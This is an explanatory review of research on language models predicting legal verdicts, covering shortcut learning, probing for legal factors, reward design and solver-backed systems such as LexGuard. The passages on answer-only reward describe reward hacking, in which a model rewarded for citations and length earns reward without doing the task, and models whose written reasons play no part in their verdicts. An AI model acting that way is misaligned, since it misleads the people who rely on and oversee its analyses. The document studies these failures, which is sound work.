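Some argue that models should be held to the standard of human judges, because judges are the alternative. Arbel and Hoffman make this argument, citing evidence that human judgment varies with mood, fatigue and the order of cases. One well-known study found that favourable parole rulings became rarer as a session went on and recovered after meal breaks, though critics attribute much of the pattern to the order in which cases were heard. Rejecting a model for failing a test that judges also fail may leave litigants worse off.

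The same argument applies to written reasons. Arbel and Hoffman quote Jerome Frank, who argued in 1930 that judges mostly work backwards from conclusions they have tentatively reached. On this view, requiring a model's analysis to report the true cause of its verdict would set a standard that judicial opinions generally don't meet.

The opposing argument starts from the duty of courts to justify their decisions, which Koref and colleagues note. A losing party must be able to challenge the reasons, and an appeal court must be able to review them. If the stated reasons had no effect on the verdict, refuting them might not change it. On this view, the judges' omissions in the war crimes experiment were a failure and do not excuse the same failure in a model.

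Arbel and Hoffman accept much of this, although they aim to promote the use of models. They argue that the public will accept legal interpretation as legitimate only if it results from human judgment. According to a footnote, Arbel was more optimistic than Hoffman about the legitimacy of model decisions.

Their results also reveal a weakness in using human judges as the standard. In a further test with 119 contracts, all six models failed on the same five, and their errors were strongly correlated. A second judge can correct the first if they make different mistakes, but a second model is less useful as a check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. A model that errs less often than a typical judge could therefore still do more damage if many courts relied on it.

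The human standard is useful for deciding whether a model would improve on current practice. It helps much less in deciding whether to trust the reasons in a particular analysis, because other people's unreliable reasons don't make that analysis reliable. A stricter standard is also easier to apply to models, because a model can be given each version of Dana's case separately, while a judge who has decided the 2 a.m. version will remember it when deciding the 2 p.m. version.

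One compromise is to let models assist judges without replacing them. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgment and not try to reproduce all of it. Arbel and Hoffman propose treating a model's reading of a contract as evidence. The party relying on it would disclose the model, version and prompt, and the other side could run its own query. The judge would decide and give reasons. This would make the model's contribution easier to challenge, but the judge could still be swayed by something the written opinion leaves out.

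## How can a model predict verdicts without having learned the rule?

A model can predict verdicts without having learned the rule if some other feature, called a shortcut, correlates with the right answer in the cases it learns from. Suppose that most stories about guilty burglars call the accused "the intruder", and most stories about innocent people don't. A model that convicts whenever that word appears will usually be right, but it will still convict Dana at 2 p.m. if the story uses the word. Shortcuts are easiest to detect when the researchers wrote the rule themselves, because they then know the right answer to every possible case.

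### A benefit rule with two conditions missing

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

- being at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man)
- having paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- being married to the patient
- not being absent from the UK
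- having capital of no more than £3,000
- living within a set distance of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or beyond it if the spouse is an out-patient

He generated 2,400 claims, half of them valid, and trained three small neural networks to tell valid claims from invalid ones. Each claim contained 12 relevant values and 52 irrelevant ones. On 2,000 new claims, the networks classified between 98.75% and 99.25% correctly.

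He then tested claimants who met every condition except possibly the one on age. Two of the networks accepted nearly all of them, including young children. The third took some account of age, but its age thresholds were far too low, and those for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on ordinary claims. None of the networks took any account of distance.

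The high scores result from how Bench-Capon generated the invalid claims. He designed equal numbers to fail each condition but filled in the other values at random, so a claim that failed on age usually failed on something else too. Suppose a network checks only four of the six conditions and treats the other two as met, and each condition fails by chance half the time. Of the 1,200 invalid claims, the network rejects the 800 designed to fail one of the four conditions it checks. It also rejects all but 25 of the other 400 (400 × 0.5⁴), because they fail at least one of those four by chance. It therefore gets 2,375 of the 2,400 claims right, or 99%.

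When each invalid claim failed only one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four of the conditions perfectly would have scored 83%, so the networks had probably learned only an approximate version of some of those four as well.

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment and measured accuracy on cases that isolate a single condition. They trained each type of network 50 times, and the table shows the range of average scores across the three types.

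| Training claims | Ordinary claims | Invalid claims fail one condition | Only age and sex decide | Only distance and patient type decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 71% to 73% | 50% to 53% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 81% to 83% | 60% to 65% | 64% to 67% |

A network that accepted every claim would score 50% in the last column, so the networks trained on 2,400 claims had learned nothing useful about distance. More data of the same kind helped, but much less than a reader might expect from the 99.8% score on ordinary claims.

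The networks could learn these conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to the two neglected conditions and removed the irrelevant values, accuracy was about 98% or higher on both. Bench-Capon also retrained his networks on claims that failed only one condition. One network then treated age much more sensibly, but its accuracy on ordinary claims stayed at 99.25%, so that measure did not show the improvement.

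Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real rule, the Dutch law on when someone must pay for harm they cause. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples were right about 98% to 99% of the time on ordinary cases. But when a case lacked only a ground for holding the person responsible, the most complex networks still imposed a duty to pay 87.5% of the time. The accuracies given elsewhere in the paper imply a lower error rate, roughly 50% to 70%, which is still poor. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to pay fail for this reason alone, so a training set of 500 would contain about four of them.

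In a 2012 commentary on Bench-Capon's paper, Verheij concluded that patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules that produced them. The legal scholar Dan Hunter had objected that the experiment was not really about law because the cases came from a fixed set of rules. Verheij agreed that it left out much of legal reasoning, such as landmark precedents and the values behind decisions. However, the fixed rules made it possible to see what the networks had failed to learn. Bench-Capon pointed out that someone who did not already know all six conditions could not have told that the networks had missed two.

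### Words that give away the result

Real judgments contain unintended shortcuts. Judges write their judgments after reaching a decision, so the wording can reveal the result. A judgment convicting Dana might say that she "failed to explain" why she was in the house, and a model could learn to convict whenever that phrase appears.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) looked for such phrases in 33,158 claims decided by the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models received a summary of the facts and a short description of the claim, then predicted whether the claimant won, lost or had some other result. A language model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome.

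The best model the researchers could inspect was a simple one that used 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek flagged 200 of them as likely to reveal the result. The researchers then trained and tested the model with and without those 200 phrases. The scores are F1, averaged over the three outcomes and multiplied by 100.

| What the predictor used | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
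| All phrases in training, but no flagged phrases in the test | 60.85 |
| No flagged phrases in training | 61.62 |
| Two human experts with the same summaries | about 51 |

With only 4% of the phrases, the model scored higher than people trained in employment law who had read the whole summary. Watson and colleagues also found that most of their trained models did better on claims where human readers had noticed a clue to the result.

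However, removing the flagged phrases before training lowered the model's performance by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that the model could still find genuine legal signals. The remaining phrases do carry information about the outcome, but some may be shortcuts too. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed with DeepSeek's sorting only 53% and 67% of the time, so the list of 200 probably missed some clues.

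It also seems to include phrases that don't reveal the verdict. One of them, "unauthorised deduction from", comes from the name of a legal claim about unpaid wages, which the claimant knows before the hearing. The phrase may predict success because such claims often succeed, but that is not a legal reason to find that a particular employer owes money. A decisive edit, such as changing whether the worker had agreed to the deduction, would test whether the model responds to the legal facts.

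### An early attempt to remove legal concepts

Researchers can also remove legal information from inside the model and see whether its predictions get worse. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) did this in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* with LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 model that classifies legal text but does not write analyses. They trained it on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict, for each article of the human rights convention, whether the applicant had claimed a violation and whether the court had found one.

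The model identified 78% of the violations but only 10% of the complaints the court had rejected. It usually labelled a rejected complaint as if nobody had made it. This suggests the model was better at recognising the kind of story that goes with a violation than at applying the conditions for one.

For each legal concept that experts had marked in the cases, the researchers then altered the model's internal representation (the numbers it computes from the text) until a simple classifier could no longer detect the concept. For 15 of the 20 concepts related to the right to a fair trial, this changed the F1 score for violations by no more than 0.03. Staliūnaitė and colleagues concluded that the predictions were not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

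The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The largest fall in their tests was 0.26, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. They call it statistically insignificant, but the published accuracies imply that the test sets contained only a few dozen cases. For 11 of the 20 concepts, the classifier had an F1 of 0 on the test cases before the alteration, so there may have been little to remove. They also removed only one concept at a time, which might change nothing if the model could rely on another. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because later researchers have applied more detailed methods to models that can also write legal analyses.

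### Which phrases drive a verdict?

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how combinations of phrases affect a model's verdict. They tested a version of Qwen2.5 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and two legal models, SaulLM 7B and BAI-Law 13B, on 100 cases from each of several English and Chinese collections. Legal experts chose ten informative phrases in each case, and the researchers hid every combination of them, producing 1,024 versions of each case. For each version, they recorded how strongly the model favoured a given verdict.

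They then broke these scores down into separate effects. An AND effect applies only when every phrase in a set is visible, and an OR effect applies when at least one is. The following invented example uses only AND effects. Suppose a model's score for convicting Dana is 1 when both "2 a.m." and "forced the door" are hidden, 1.5 when only the hour is visible, 2 when only the forced door is visible, and 4 when both are. The joint effect of the two phrases is:

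4 − 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 1.5

Together they add 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. We would expect a model that applies the definition of burglary to show large joint effects, because no element is enough without the others.

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or "forbidden" (misleading, such as another defendant's actions). An AND effect counted as reliable if it involved at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR effect counted in proportion to its relevant phrases. By this standard, more than half of the effects behind the models' judgments were unsound. Most involved only a few phrases, and roughly 60% of their combined strength cancelled out because some effects supported the verdict and others opposed it.

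In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM correctly found Andy guilty of assault, but reliable effects made up only 41.5% of the total effect strength. The phrase "with a shovel", which describes Bob's weapon, raised the score for convicting Andy by 0.93, more than any relevant phrase did.

The standard is probably too strict in cases like this. A reader has to use the facts about Bob to see that Andy did not cause the death and is therefore guilty only of the lesser crime. Yet any AND effect that includes one of those facts counts as unsound, even if it helps the model tell the two men apart. Hiding phrases also produces texts unlike any real case, so a model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it decides the complete story.

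The method also scores the verdict directly from the case, without a chain of thought in between. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that their results challenge the belief that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning, but the experiment doesn't test models while they reason that way.

A second case is easier to interpret because it resembles a neutral edit. Two men robbed someone at knifepoint. SaulLM gave the verdict "robbery" when the victim was a judge, but answered "not mentioned" when the researchers made the victim a volunteer. An irrelevant detail changed the verdict even though more than 80% of the effects counted as reliable in both versions.

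### Legal factors inside the model

A model might rely on shortcuts because it has no internal representation of the legally important facts. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026), Zhang and Ashley looked for such representations in Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 26 factors from trade-secret law, which are a later version of the dimensions in HYPO, and generated about 7,900 short passages. One passage describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which shows a lack of security measures.

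The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect each factor from the numbers inside the model. They scored it by how often it ranked a passage with the factor above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For every factor in all three models, the best classifier scored at least 0.998. They also used a tool that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of separate features. For each factor, a single feature scored at least 0.86.

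A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well as classifiers that used the models' internal states, so the experiment cannot show whether the models represent the legal factor or just the words that usually express it. In Qwen3 1.7B, the same internal feature was the best single indicator of two facts that a trade-secret lawyer would treat as different: that a rival could work out the secret by examining the product, and that the rival had done so.

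Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording, for instance by having someone other than the owner take the security measures. They also propose strengthening or suppressing a feature to see whether the model's output changes. Without such a test, we know only that these small models contain information about the factors, not whether that information influences a verdict.

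### What answer-only reward leaves open

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The simplest reward for a legal question is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the written analysis.

Suppose a developer trains a model this way on 100 burglary stories, and the presence or absence of the word "intruder" matches the correct verdict in 95 of them. A model that convicts whenever the word appears and acquits otherwise gets an average reward of 0.95, compared with 1.00 for a model that applies the definition of burglary. Both get the same reward on the 95 stories where the word matches the verdict.

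The first model fails on pairs of stories that differ only in a decisive fact, such as whether the entry was at 2 a.m. or 2 p.m. The word "intruder" appears in both stories or in neither, so the model gives the same verdict twice and gets exactly one right. Like a model that always convicts, it scores 50% on the individual cases but zero on pair accuracy and correct-flip rate.

The missing 0.05 does give training a reason to prefer the definition, but a common method may make little use of it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and training compares their rewards:

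advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Suppose our model follows the word "intruder" 99% of the time and writes six answers to each story. For each of the five exceptional stories, the chance that at least one answer gives the correct verdict is only about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). Usually all six are wrong and earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

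This makes the shortcut possible but not inevitable. Repeated training on the exceptions may eventually correct it, and a model that already knows the definition of burglary may never adopt it. Relying on the word would also bring much less reward if the training set contained many contrasting pairs. A memorised majority rule can act as a shortcut too if most of the training cases come from places that follow it.

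The reward constrains the written analysis even less than it constrains the verdict. A model could get every verdict right, including those for the edited cases, and earn the full reward while writing reasons that played no part in its decisions.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Some developers have added a reward for the reasoning. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, compare the model's internal score for an answer with and without the reasoning that precedes it. In simplified form, their reward is:

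reward = format score + correctness score × S(0.2 × gain)

The gain is how much the reasoning raises the model's score for its answer, and S is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reasoning makes no difference, a correct answer earns half its correctness score. That share rises to 73% with a gain of 5 and falls to 27% with a gain of −5. An answer with a correctness score of zero earns nothing from this part of the formula, however large the gain.

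Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on Chinese legal tasks with this reward and, separately, with an ordinary answer reward. The average score was 73.45 with the new reward and 70.48 with the ordinary one. About three-quarters of the gain came from sentencing predictions, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 67.1%. On the other four tasks, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.8.

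The new reward favours reasoning that is connected to the answer, but the connection need not be a legal one. If a model writes that Dana must be guilty because the story calls her an intruder, and this makes it more confident in a correct conviction, the reward goes up. Dai and colleagues did not test their models on edited facts. When Sadhu and colleagues swapped the legal authority, a reconstruction of LegalΔ showed no clear advantage over the model it was built on.

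*Unilaw-R1* (2025) instead used another language model to judge whether each output was legally valid, including whether it moved properly from a rule and the facts to a conclusion. This can penalise a bad argument, but a plausible analysis could earn the full reward even if its reasons did not affect the verdict.

Rewarding the appearance of legal writing would be worse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers deliberately gave Qwen3 8B a reward that depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. Citations had the most weight, and a wrong answer could earn as much as a right one. The paper's subtitle calls the result "strategic abstention", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted.

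Other recent systems differ in how much of the reasoning they reward. The outcome reward in *LegalEvolver* (2026) scores the articles of law, the charges and the prison term. *JPO* (2026) also rewards the links from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence. *JPO* reports that, in tests on changed facts, the model became more sensitive to decisive facts, though some failures remained. This is the most relevant result here, but JPO also uses step-by-step training examples and two changes to the training algorithm, so the improvement may not come from the reward.

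The claim that answer-only reward causes unfaithful legal analysis is an inference from how the reward works, since none of the published results described here isolates the reward's effect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same cases, rewarding one only for its answers and the other for its reasoning as well, then compare their correct-flip rates and check whether each model's written reasons affected its verdicts.

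## What makes verdicts follow the legally relevant facts?

In tests by Chen and colleagues, changing the prompt did little to help GPT-5.2 respond to edited facts. On groups of similar offences, instructions to match the facts to each legal element reduced the share of exact answers from 58.6% to 55.8%, while worked examples raised it to 62.5%. Researchers have achieved larger effects by having a separate program apply the law, or by training the model further.

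### Leaving the law to a solver

LexGuard, which Chen and colleagues built on GPT-5.2, separates finding the facts from applying the law. Before it handles any case, a language model helps to turn each statute into logical conditions:

article conditions AND clause conditions → range of penalties

The article conditions cover who can commit the offence, what conduct it involves and which interest the law protects. The clause conditions cover intent, harm, causation, amounts and exceptions. The team then checks the rules for contradictions and tests whether known cases trigger the expected provisions.

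LexGuard's statutes are Chinese, but common-law burglary would fit the same form:

burglary = breaking AND entry AND dwelling AND another's property AND night AND intent to commit a felony

Two agents, both running on GPT-5.2, would read Dana's story. One takes the prosecutor's side and looks for facts that support liability. The other takes the defence's side and looks for missing elements and exceptions. Each proposes statutes and records facts, with the passage that supports each fact. (The published prompt that asks the defence agent for statutes tells it to support the prosecution. This may be a misprint, but if the team used it, the two sides were less opposed than the design suggests.)

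A further prompt combines the two accounts into fields, such as "hour: 2". The solver is Z3, the logic program that also checked the formulas about non-disclosure agreements. At 2 a.m., all six conditions hold and Z3 keeps the burglary charge. Changing the hour to 2 p.m. makes the night condition fail, so Z3 rejects the charge, however incriminating the other facts are. A red door makes no difference because no condition involves colour. A language model then writes up the result, instructed to use only the statutes and penalties that Z3 has approved.

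### How much does the solver help?

LexGuard did better than GPT-5.2 on every measure in this table. (Change alignment appears to measure how well the new lists of articles match the correct ones.)

| Measure | GPT-5.2 used directly | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Exact selection among similar offences | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| Same list of articles after misleading additions | 0.06 | 0.26 |
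| F1 on specific provisions in real cases | 75.5 | 79.0 |

The comparison in the second row, which looks the most impressive, may be uneven because the two systems probably faced different sets of cases. A breakdown by group of offences implies that LexGuard made 28 errors, which at its published error rate means it was tested on 248 cases. No whole number of correct answers out of 248 gives GPT-5.2's exact figure of 58.57%. LexGuard's errors were also concentrated. In three groups, including smuggling and safety accidents, it got all four cases wrong.

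The last row is also uncertain because Chen and colleagues give two scores for GPT-5.2 alone on the same collection. One is 75.5, and the other, from an experiment that removed parts of LexGuard one at a time, is 69.9. The difference is larger than LexGuard's lead in the table. The same experiment does show that the solver matters, because without Z3 LexGuard's score fell to 61.0, well below that of GPT-5.2 alone. Opposing agents therefore seem to be of little use unless something rejects their bad suggestions.

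An average case takes about ten calls to the language model and 107 seconds, and costs $0.08. At that price, running both versions of all 8,000 pairs 20 times each would cost about $26,000.

### Do the extracted facts follow the case?

LexGuard's choice of statute depends on the recorded hour by construction, whereas with an ordinary model a tester has to find out by experiment whether the hour affects the verdict. If its explanation is that the burglary charge failed because it was daytime, that is the actual reason Z3 rejected the charge. This guarantee does not cover the exact punishment, because a language model chooses it from a range that Z3 supplies.

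The recorded facts can still differ from the story, as they did in Chen and colleagues' own drug case. The case description says that the seller was arrested and confessed, but both agents recorded that he had turned himself in. They also recorded previous convictions, although the printed description mentions only administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. Z3 made no logical mistake when it then approved Article 67, on surrender and confession, and Article 65, on repeat offenders, because both articles followed from the facts it received.

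A score that checks only article numbers could miss the invented surrender, because Article 67 was correct in this case even without one. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran L4M, an earlier version of the system, on the same case. L4M kept Article 67 based on the confession alone. Both versions proposed two years in prison, while the court had imposed one year and two months.

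Missing facts cause a similar problem. LexGuard prompts the model to choose the most reasonable default for a field when the case gives too little information. If Dana's story never mentioned the hour, the model might enter "night" because burglaries in its training data usually happen at night. The word "intruder" might lead it to record an intent to steal. The shortcut would then affect the recorded facts instead of affecting the verdict directly, and Z3 could not detect it.

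What Z3 checks also matters. Chen and colleagues mostly describe a test of whether the legal conditions can be satisfied, but their formal definition requires the conditions to follow from the facts. If the hour is unknown, it could have been night, so the burglary charge would pass the first test but fail the second, which is the one a criminal court needs.

When the facts and the proposed statutes conflict, Z3 identifies the conflicting statements and the language model revises its work. L4M allows up to three rounds of revision. For Dana at 2 p.m., either dropping the burglary charge or changing the recorded hour to 2 a.m. would resolve the conflict, and choosing the right revision requires checking the story.

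This dependence on extraction probably explains why LexGuard still changed its list of articles in about three-quarters of the cases with misleading additions. The added text can alter the facts or statutes that the agents propose before Z3 checks anything, because the agents read it along with the case. About half of the originally correct lists became wrong.

A tester can check this stage directly by comparing the fields from the two versions of Dana's story, which should differ only in the hour. But the system would still need a rule for dusk. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't yet handle case law or deliberately vague legal terms.

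### Training on sound and flawed analyses

Further training is meant to improve the model's own decisions. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, on pairs of legal analyses, one flawed and one sound. The small model first answers a question and explains its answer. A stronger model diagnoses the mistakes and turns them into general instructions for making similar ones, such as ignoring the time frame when calculating a limitation period. It then follows these instructions to write flawed analyses of many questions, and writes a sound analysis for each.

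The researchers keep the pairs that confuse the small model most:

difficulty = confidence in the flawed analysis − confidence in the sound one

If the small model gives the flawed analysis a 70% chance of being correct and the sound one 40%, the difficulty is 0.3. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write the sound analysis and less likely to write the flawed one.

With Qwen3 30B as the teacher, the 1.7B model's accuracy on questions about consumer contracts rose from 79% to 96%. Another model found no error in 89% of its analyses, up from 70%. On tax questions, accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, but only 42% of the analyses passed the same check.

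These results measure ordinary accuracy and writing quality, not how the model responds to edited facts. Both analyses in a training pair concern the same facts, so a model could learn to prefer an analysis that discusses the hour of Dana's entry without learning to acquit her when the hour changes.

### Guiding attention with a causal graph

In *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026) tried to make a predictor focus on legally important words. The predictor is based on ALBERT, a small model that classifies text without writing an analysis.

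A program picks keywords from past cases, and a large language model discards those that are not elements of the offences. A statistical method then draws a graph of which factors appear to cause which outcomes, and the language model helps decide the direction of uncertain links. The researchers estimate the strength of each link by comparing similar cases with and without the factor. They use these estimates in training:

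loss = prediction error + λ × sum over words of (attention − causal strength)²

Attention is the weight the predictor gives each word. The second term penalises the predictor for giving a word much more or less weight than its estimated causal strength, and λ sets how much this term counts.

On Chinese cases involving easily confused charges, the method was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the best alternative. Without the causal constraint on attention, its accuracy fell to 86.2%. These results again come from ordinary cases. Liang and colleagues also tested robustness, but they altered the graph, not the facts of the cases.

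Editing the facts would be a particularly useful test here because the keyword filter removes names, places and dates as noise. It also keeps only nouns and verbs, so it would probably discard "2 a.m." from Dana's story. Training could then push the predictor's attention away from the fact that decides her case.

### Correcting a bias towards guilt

Wang and colleagues tested their method, PROSE, on cases with edited facts. It aims to reduce what they call guilty bias, a model's tendency to convict even after an edit has removed the legal basis for the charge. Their earlier adjustments to the model's internal state had turned wrongful convictions into acquittals but also weakened correct convictions.

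PROSE first looks for a small adjustment that would correct each wrongful conviction in the training set. It reduces the part of that adjustment that also affects correct convictions. It then calculates a permanent change to the model's weights that keeps the following total low:

error in reproducing the adjustments + unwanted change on correctly decided cases + size of the weight change

On 1,150 new pairs of cases, the altered Qwen3-8B-Base convicted in 8.4% of the innocent cases and acquitted in 8.6% of the guilty ones. The altered model got both verdicts right in 76% of the pairs where the original model had convicted both times.

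A model could also reduce wrongful convictions by becoming more reluctant to convict anyone. Wang and colleagues checked for this by lowering the original model's preference for guilt equally in every case until it corrected as many wrongful convictions as PROSE did. This adjustment reversed 17.5% of the original model's correct convictions. PROSE also reversed some, but at 8.5% it was more selective than a general shift towards acquittal.

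It helped less consistently when the researchers removed evidence instead of adding or changing facts. The table shows results for texts from two other collections of cases. Half of the texts in each collection contain enough evidence to establish the charge.

| Collection | Model | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRD, 280 texts | Original | 85.0% | 3.6% | 55.7% |
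| LeCaRD, 280 texts | After PROSE | 45.7% | 13.6% | 70.4% |
| Criminal-S, 800 texts | Original | 63.0% | 3.3% | 66.9% |
| Criminal-S, 800 texts | After PROSE | 49.5% | 13.8% | 68.4% |

On Criminal-S, the rise in wrongful acquittals almost cancelled out the fall in wrongful convictions. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

### Learning the edits instead of the law

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs had made Qwen3-8B-Base almost perfect on new pairs but more likely to convict when a text lacked evidence.

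The design of the training pairs may explain this. In the innocent versions, the text supplied a reason to acquit. For insanity, for example, the editing instructions required a statement that a forensic psychiatric evaluation had taken place. A model could therefore do well by convicting unless it found a familiar excuse. That strategy fails when a text lacks evidence, because the model finds no excuse and convicts.

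The different kind of edit may not be the only cause. The texts also came from different collections, and GPT-5.6 Sol prepared them, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the training edits. But Wang and colleagues also compared four versions of the same 200 Criminal-S cases, each with less support for the charge than the last. The fine-tuned model strongly favoured guilt even when only the accusation remained. After PROSE, the model favoured guilt less strongly as evidence was removed, and favoured acquittal when only the accusation remained. It still leaned slightly towards guilt when some evidence remained but a necessary fact was missing.

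A tester can exclude some kinds of edit from training to find out whether a model has learned the law or only the edits. Suppose a model has trained only on burglary stories in which the edit moves the entry from 2 a.m. to 2 p.m. The following tests would show how far its learning extends.

| New test | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A different burglary, moved to 2 p.m. | Not guilty | The model has not learned even the trained edit reliably |
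| Entry at 2 a.m. through an open door | Not guilty | It has learned about the hour but not the other elements |
| The story gives no indication of the time | Not guilty | It convicts unless the text supplies an excuse |
| Entry at 2 a.m., after the neighbour left at 2 p.m. | Guilty | It acquits whenever "2 p.m." appears |

Wang and colleagues applied only the part of PROSE learned from justifications, such as self-defence, and tested it on edits to personal responsibility, such as age or insanity. The altered model got both verdicts right in 63.6% of the pairs where the original model had convicted twice. The correction therefore also works on a kind of edit it was not learned from. However, the same language model wrote both kinds of edit under similar instructions, so a shared style could have helped. Lawyers could write the test cases to rule this out.

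A system can benefit from a narrow choice of test edits even if it never trains on edited cases. The L4M team created test cases by inserting facts that trigger particular statutes. If they built LexGuard's test set the same way, the edits closely match the conditions already in LexGuard's rules. Edits based on an exception found only in case law would be a harder test, because LexGuard has no rules for case law.
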